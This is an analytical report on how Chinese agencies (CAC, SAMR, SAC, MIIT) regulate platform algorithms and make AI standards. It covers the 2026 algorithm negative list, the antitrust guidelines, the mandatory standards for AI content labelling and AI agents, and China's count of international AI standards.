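The party's cyberspace commission issued the algorithm negative list in January 2026. Southern Metropolis Daily's *监管剑指算法透明、费率规范* (2026) reports that the list targets 19 large platforms in fields such as ride-hailing, freight, online shopping, travel and ticketing. The CAC met representatives of the 19 platforms early in the year and pressed them to fix the problems on the list, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026).

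By May, 14 platforms had carried out 63 measures and made 139 commitments, and they had deadlines for another 125 items. The measures included lower caps on commissions, clearer displays of discounts, and controls on dynamic pricing and automatic price-adjustment tools. TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026) lists Trip.com among the companies that made pledges. Trip.com was making these pledges about its algorithms to the CAC four months into SAMR's investigation of its pricing tools.

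The tools differ in what an agency has to prove and what it can do next:

| Tool | Who runs it | What an agency must show | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Monopoly Law (abuse of dominance) | SAMR | Dominance, the conduct and harm to competition | Fine of 1% to 10% of annual sales, and confiscation |
| Platform Pricing Rules | NDRC, SAMR and CAC | A forbidden pricing practice | Warnings, and fines under existing laws |
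| Algorithm negative list | CAC | A practice on the list | Pledges, deadlines and inspections, with penalties under existing laws |

The CAC obtained pledges from 14 companies in about four months, while SAMR needed six months and a large investigation to penalise one company. The totals count what companies did or promised, but don't show whether customers paid less or merchants kept more of their income. A clearer discount label and a large cut in commission could each count as one measure.

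The CAC has acknowledged part of the problem. According to a Yicai editorial, *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多“工具”* (2026), the CAC complained in May that a few platforms were correcting problems selectively, or refusing to change until others did. If only one platform cuts its commission, it loses income to its competitors, so some of this reluctance is predictable. A list that applies to all the large platforms at once could help, but only if the CAC checks that they comply. It said it would carry out special inspections and punish serious cases.

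### Can two agencies fine the same conduct?

Article 29 of China's Administrative Punishment Law, as revised in 2021, bars agencies from fining a party more than once for the same illegal act. If the act breaks several laws that each carry a fine, the agency applies the law with the highest fine. Article 25 normally gives jurisdiction to the agency that opens a case first. Agencies that disagree must negotiate and, if that fails, ask their common superior to decide.

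Article 25 partly settles which agency acts first when a platform charges loyal customers more, which the Algorithm Provisions leave open. If the CAC fines a travel site for this under the Personal Information Protection Law, SAMR cannot fine it again for the same act. This bars only a second fine, so SAMR could in principle still order the site to stop or confiscate illegal gains.

Deciding what counts as one act is harder. The CAC could describe the offence as misuse of personal data and SAMR as illegal pricing. A dispute between them might also be difficult to refer to a higher authority, because SAMR answers to the State Council and the CAC is formally a party body.

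### SAMR's guidelines and the Beijing cases

SAMR explained its view of platform algorithms in February, five months before the Trip.com decision, when it published its antitrust guidelines for internet platforms, the *互联网平台反垄断合规指引* (2026). Article 14 gives a dominant platform's demand for the lowest price as an example of abuse. It adds that the same demand from a platform without dominance may amount to a monopoly agreement.

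Under Article 15 of the guidelines, differences in customers' purchase history, preferences or spending habits do not make their trading conditions different. A dominant platform therefore cannot defend price discrimination by arguing that a frequent traveller and a first-time visitor are different kinds of customer. Article 6 gives competing platforms that use algorithms to agree on prices or commission rates as an example of a cartel. Article 8 covers a platform that helps its merchants collude, for instance by signing matching price agreements with each of them.

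Article 27 suggests that platforms screen their pricing, ranking and recommendation algorithms for discrimination and excessive price changes. It also encourages them to make the algorithms' logic transparent and explainable, withdraw algorithms that create risks, and keep full audit records. Article 37 describes the guidelines as general guidance without binding force, so a company does not break the law by ignoring them, although it may find it harder to defend itself in an antitrust investigation.

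On 15 September, after the Trip.com decision, SAMR and the culture and tourism ministry met the main hotel-booking platforms and told them to check their own businesses for exclusive deals and demands for the lowest price. Four days later, Beijing's market regulator announced investigations into companies behind Fliggy (Alibaba's travel platform), Tongcheng, Tujia and Meituan. The companies said they would cooperate.

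The headline of The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) is misleading about the legal basis. In a notice carried by Xinhua, the Beijing regulator cited the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and the E-commerce Law, not the Anti-Monopoly Law, and said it was following SAMR's instructions. These laws suit a case against several competitors, which are unlikely to all dominate the same market.

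The notice does not specify what the companies are suspected of doing. Global Times' *Beijing probes 4 online hotel, travel booking platforms in fair competition push* (2026) attributes complaints about high commissions, forced bundling and opaque data to the Beijing regulator. Southern Metropolis Daily attributes almost the same complaints to the China Hospitality Association, which represents hotels. The complaints are a reasonable guide to the industry's grievances, but they are not yet findings against the four companies.

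On 20 September SAMR promised to supervise platforms' data, algorithms, rules and traffic more closely, the state broadcaster CCTV reported in *算法要透明，平台要尽责* (2026). The promise closely follows the wording of China's current five-year plan, so it is better evidence of settled national policy than of a new SAMR initiative. A proposed revision of the E-commerce Law would have more practical effect. According to the Yicai editorial, it would add percentage-based fines and allow regulators to suspend parts of a business. SAMR could then impose much larger penalties without first proving dominance.

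### AI products

All these cases concern algorithms that run a marketplace. SAMR's involvement with AI products such as chatbots is narrower and has more to do with how companies sell them. In 2026 SAMR summoned platforms over AI "red envelope" promotions, in which companies gave out money or discounts to attract users to their AI apps. The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* lists "promotional practices involving new technologies" among the areas that Chinese regulators examined more closely that year.

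SAMR can object to such a promotion if the company misstates the reward or hides the conditions, regardless of the chatbot's quality. Its advertising powers work similarly. If a company uses AI to invent a doctor who recommends a food supplement, SAMR can treat the advertisement as false without examining the model.

The two categories are becoming harder to separate as platforms add AI to their pricing systems. Trip.com used an "AI business assistant" alongside its price-adjustment assistant to detect price differences and prompt changes, and SAMR treated both tools as means of enforcing the lowest-price demand. The February guidelines also warn platforms against using AI to exchange sensitive information with competitors or to fix resale prices automatically.

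## Technical standards: formal authority and practical control

SAMR and SAC, the standards authority within it, publish China's national AI standards, but other agencies and their institutes write most of the content. Standards set common technical requirements, such as the size of a warning label or the tests a product should pass.

### How China makes a national standard

The Standardization Law, which the NPC Standing Committee revised in 2017, divides national standards into mandatory and recommended ones. Mandatory standards cover health, the safety of people and property, national security, the environment, and the basic needs of economic and social management. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails to meet one. Recommended standards are voluntary, though a contract or another rule can require a company to follow them.

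Under SAMR's 2020 rules on mandatory national standards (*强制性国家标准管理办法*), a ministry first consults other ministries and then proposes a project to SAC. The ministry must name the agency that will enforce the standard and the law under which that agency can punish violations. SAC invites public comments, normally for at least 30 days, and decides whether the project goes ahead.

The ministry then organises the drafting, which it can assign to a technical committee, a standing group of experts from companies, institutes and government. The ministry normally publishes the draft for at least 60 days, and people who did not write it carry out a technical review. SAC then numbers the standard and publishes it under authority from the State Council. The ministry normally has up to two years for its part, and SAC has two months.

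On paper, SAC has more authority over recommended standards, because the law makes it responsible for formulating them. But the law also requires a technical committee to draft and review them, so the people who run the committee still have a large say.

Two other kinds of document matter for AI: industry standards, which ministries issue for their own sectors, and "practice guides" from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

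| Document | Who is responsible for the content | Who publishes it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The ministry that organised the drafting | SAMR and SAC | Yes |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAC, with a technical committee as drafter | SAMR and SAC | Not by itself |
| Industry standard | A ministry, such as MIIT | The ministry, which files it with SAC | Not normally |
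| TC260 practice guide | TC260's secretariat | TC260's secretariat | No |

In a January 2026 draft on the safe use of AI, TC260's secretariat describes its practice guides as technical documents "related to standards" that it organises and issues itself. A guide can still be an early sign of a binding rule. The law firm HSF Kramer lists an August 2023 TC260 practice guide on labelling AI-generated content, which came about 18 months before SAMR published a mandatory standard on the same subject.

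### Who runs TC260

TC260 is formally a committee of SAC, but the speakers at its March 2026 meeting reflect the CAC's lead. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, as the committee's chairman. SAMR's speaker was much more junior, the deputy head of one of its departments.

Analysts generally classify TC260 by who controls it in practice. Sheehan places it among the organisations under the CAC. Rogier Creemers did the same in an interview with Kuo, in *In a League of Its Own*, and said the CAC had "direct authority" over the committee.

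The CAC leads TC260, but MIIT also has influence over it. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to MIIT, handles much of the committee's daily work as its secretariat and helps draft many of its documents.

### How the CAC shapes standards for advanced AI

In September 2024 TC260 released an AI safety governance framework that classifies AI risks and suggests responses. SESEC (2025) reported that the CAC endorsed the framework and that TC260 followed it in January 2025 with a draft plan of the standards needed to deal with those risks. The plan covered weaknesses in models, data and systems, as well as risks from how people use AI.

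TC260 and CNCERT, a cybersecurity coordination body under the CAC, published a second version of the framework in September 2025, with significant attention to extreme risks, including loss of human control. Sheehan writes that the framework's list of risks is now the roadmap for new batches of standards.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the framework as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. That was a fair description at the time, but the CAC has since used the same committee to prepare binding standards.

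Much of this work now takes place in Working Group 9 (WG9), TC260's group on AI safety. English sources also call it the AI security group, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026) records that TC260 invited members on 20 March 2026. The committee formally set up the group at a meeting in Zhuhai that began on 31 March.

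SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that the group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. By its second full meeting, in May, the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

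Two of WG9's projects are for mandatory standards. One supports the Human-like AI Measures, and the group's leaders expect that standard to be approved for publication in April 2027. The measures took effect in July 2026, so companies will have to comply for about nine months before they see the final technical requirements.

The other, proposed by the CAC, covers AI agents, programs that can use the tools on a phone, computer or cloud service to carry out tasks. Developers would have to keep logs, provide for human intervention in high-risk operations, and build in an emergency shutdown. Some of the people SESEC heard from objected that nobody had clearly defined an agent, that the technology was immature, and that binding rules could hold back innovation.

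The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) has approved a project to write a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for AI agent applications. Its notice of 27 June 2026, *关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知*, puts the CAC's party office in charge of the standard and entrusts the work to TC260. China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT have 18 months to draft it.

WG9 may become important for frontier AI, as Sheehan expects, but most of its early projects concern everyday uses. The March agenda includes standards for government chatbots, code generation, training data and the protection of minors. None of the project titles mentions loss of control or help with building weapons. The agent standard comes closest to addressing loss of control because it includes a shutdown requirement.

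### MIIT's standards bodies

CESI also has a leading role in SC42, a separate national subcommittee for AI standards. SESEC (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended SC42's December 2025 meeting, which included 12 working group sessions. SC42's priorities in July 2025 included benchmarks for computing power and large models, which are closer to MIIT's interest in industry than to the CAC's interest in safety and content.

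MIIT can also issue industry standards in its own name, but SAMR's 2023 rules on such standards limit this power. A ministry should not make an industry standard where a recommended national one exists, or for technical requirements that cut across ministries or industries. It also cannot use one to create a licence or to decide which agency regulates a product. Many AI methods cut across industries, so these limits will probably move general AI standards to the national level, where SAC has a say.

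### From legal duty to label

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content show how the agencies divide the work in practice. The CAC set out the legal duty in its *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on 14 March with three co-issuers, none of them SAMR. The notice issuing the measures is addressed to the country's cyberspace, communications, police and broadcasting offices, but not to local market regulators.

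The measures require AI services to put visible labels on content that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms that carry the content must check for labels and add their own information. Article 11 also requires services to follow mandatory national standards, which ties the legal duty to the technical method.

That method is in GB 45438-2025, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). Its cover lists SAMR and SAC as publishers and is dated 28 February 2025, two weeks before the CAC released the measures. The standard nevertheless cites the measures as its basis, so the agencies must have prepared the two texts together. Both took effect on 1 September.

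The foreword lists the CAC's party office as the body that proposed the standard and is in charge of it. It does not mention TC260, because SAMR's 2020 rules forbid mandatory standards from naming their drafters in the foreword. Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) attributes the final text to TC260 and SAMR. TC260 probably drafted the standard, since it wrote the earlier guide and the later ones, but the official text confirms only that SAMR published it.

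Covers can mislead on this point. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists SAMR and SAC as the authors in its translation of a draft on training data, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), but it found the text on TC260's website.

The labelling standard is very specific. A visible label on a picture must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, plus a word for "generated" or "synthesised". It must sit at an edge or corner, in text at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side. On an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, this means 54 pixels:

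1,080 × 0.05 = 54

A video must show its label on the opening frame for at least two seconds. An audio file can carry either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

The hidden label is a line of text in the file's metadata under the heading "AIGC". It records the service that made the content, an ID number for the content, and whether the content is AI-generated (1), possibly AI-generated (2) or suspected to be AI-generated (3). It also has fields for the platform that distributes the file. The standard allows digital watermarks but doesn't require them.

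Suppose someone makes a short film with an AI app and posts it on a video site. The app puts "AI-generated" on the opening picture and writes its name and a "1" into the metadata. The video site checks the file, tells viewers that the film is AI-generated, and adds its own name and number to the metadata.

Some details followed in lower-level guidance. On 28 August 2025, four days before the standard took effect, TC260 adopted a practice guide that explains how to write the hidden label into JPEG, PNG and other image files. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025) describes the guide as a way to implement the mandatory standard.

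Article 13 of the measures assigns enforcement to the cyberspace, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities. SAMR, which published the technical method, is not among them. It may still be able to enforce the method, because the Standardization Law lets authorities punish breaches of mandatory standards under product quality and consumer law, which SAMR enforces.

SAMR has a clearer role in online sales. HSF Kramer notes that SAMR and the CAC jointly issued rules on livestream shopping in December 2025. The rules require sellers to label any AI-generated presenter clearly and keep the label on display throughout.

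### The 2024 plans

Three plans from 2024 show which agencies decide what standards China needs, and a different agency is listed first among the issuers of each. SAMR led the *贯彻实施《国家标准化发展纲要》行动计划（2024—2025年）* (2024), a general plan for standards issued in March with 17 other bodies, including the CAC, the NDRC, MOST and MIIT. In May, the CAC was listed first on an action plan for "informatization" standards, which cover digital technology and its use across the economy and government. HSF Kramer names SAMR and MIIT as the other two issuers.

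MIIT led the plan that deals most directly with AI, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), and issued it in June with the CAC, the NDRC and SAC. The four agencies set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and wanted China to help draft at least 20 international ones.

The June guidelines divide AI standards into seven areas. Six deal mainly with foundations, technology, products and industrial uses, and the seventh covers safety and governance. This fits the division of work between MIIT and the CAC, although the guidelines do not formally assign areas to agencies. MOST is absent from both the May plan and the June guidelines, which fits its smaller role in domestic AI rules.

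By September 2025, China had issued 30 national AI standards and was working on another 84, according to SAMR figures cited by HSF Kramer. These figures leave out industry standards, so they don't show whether the agencies were on course for their target of 50.

### International standards

SAMR also promotes Chinese standards abroad. An official in its standards innovation department said at a press conference on 24 November that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards (Yan, 2026, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*). Of these, 29 are foundational and cover subjects such as data governance and security. The other 49 are for specific sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing, and SAMR coordinated 15 technical bodies to develop them.

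The count measures how often China has led work on an international AI standard. It is some evidence of effort and organisation, since leading a project takes experts, time and support from other countries. It does not measure how many companies use the standards, how strict they are, or how much of each Chinese proposal survived negotiation. The report does not separate published standards from those still in development.

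In the figure of 78, a standard for smart water management counts the same as the one on generative AI risks that China has proposed with several other countries, so the figure doesn't measure influence over AI safety either. It is also only loosely comparable with the 2024 target of 20, which was for standards China took part in, while the 78 are standards it leads.

### Does publishing standards give SAMR a check on other agencies?

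The law gives SAC powers to stop or delay a standard. In 2017 its head, Tian Shihong, told the NPC Standing Committee that too many bodies were making mandatory standards, which overlapped and contradicted one another. The revised law let SAC decide which projects go ahead. Under SAMR's 2020 rules, SAC numbers a mandatory standard only if it fits with existing ones and the drafters have dealt properly with major disagreements.

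SAC can also mediate when ministries disagree over a standard. If MIIT and the CAC each proposed a mandatory standard for AI agents, SAC could withhold approval until they had removed the conflicts.

But these powers concern consistency and procedure more than technical choices. The ministry that organises the drafting of a standard is responsible for its content and also drafts any official interpretation that SAC later issues. If mediation fails, the dispute goes to a joint meeting of ministries, so SAC does not make the final decision.

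The range of SAC's work also makes it unlikely to overrule the CAC on how an AI agent should shut down. The June 2026 notice that approved the agent standard covers 29 projects, from heated cigarettes to electric wheelchairs, and puts MIIT in charge of 21 of them, mostly for machinery. Still, SAC may have rejected or changed other AI proposals in private, since it has to explain a refusal only to the ministry concerned.

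Public evidence suggests that SAMR mostly formalises other agencies' AI standards, but has more control when the subject falls within its own remit. For example, the same June notice includes a mandatory standard on how online trading platforms check and display their merchants' credentials. SAMR is in charge of that project and is one of its two drafters, alongside the China National Institute of Standardization.
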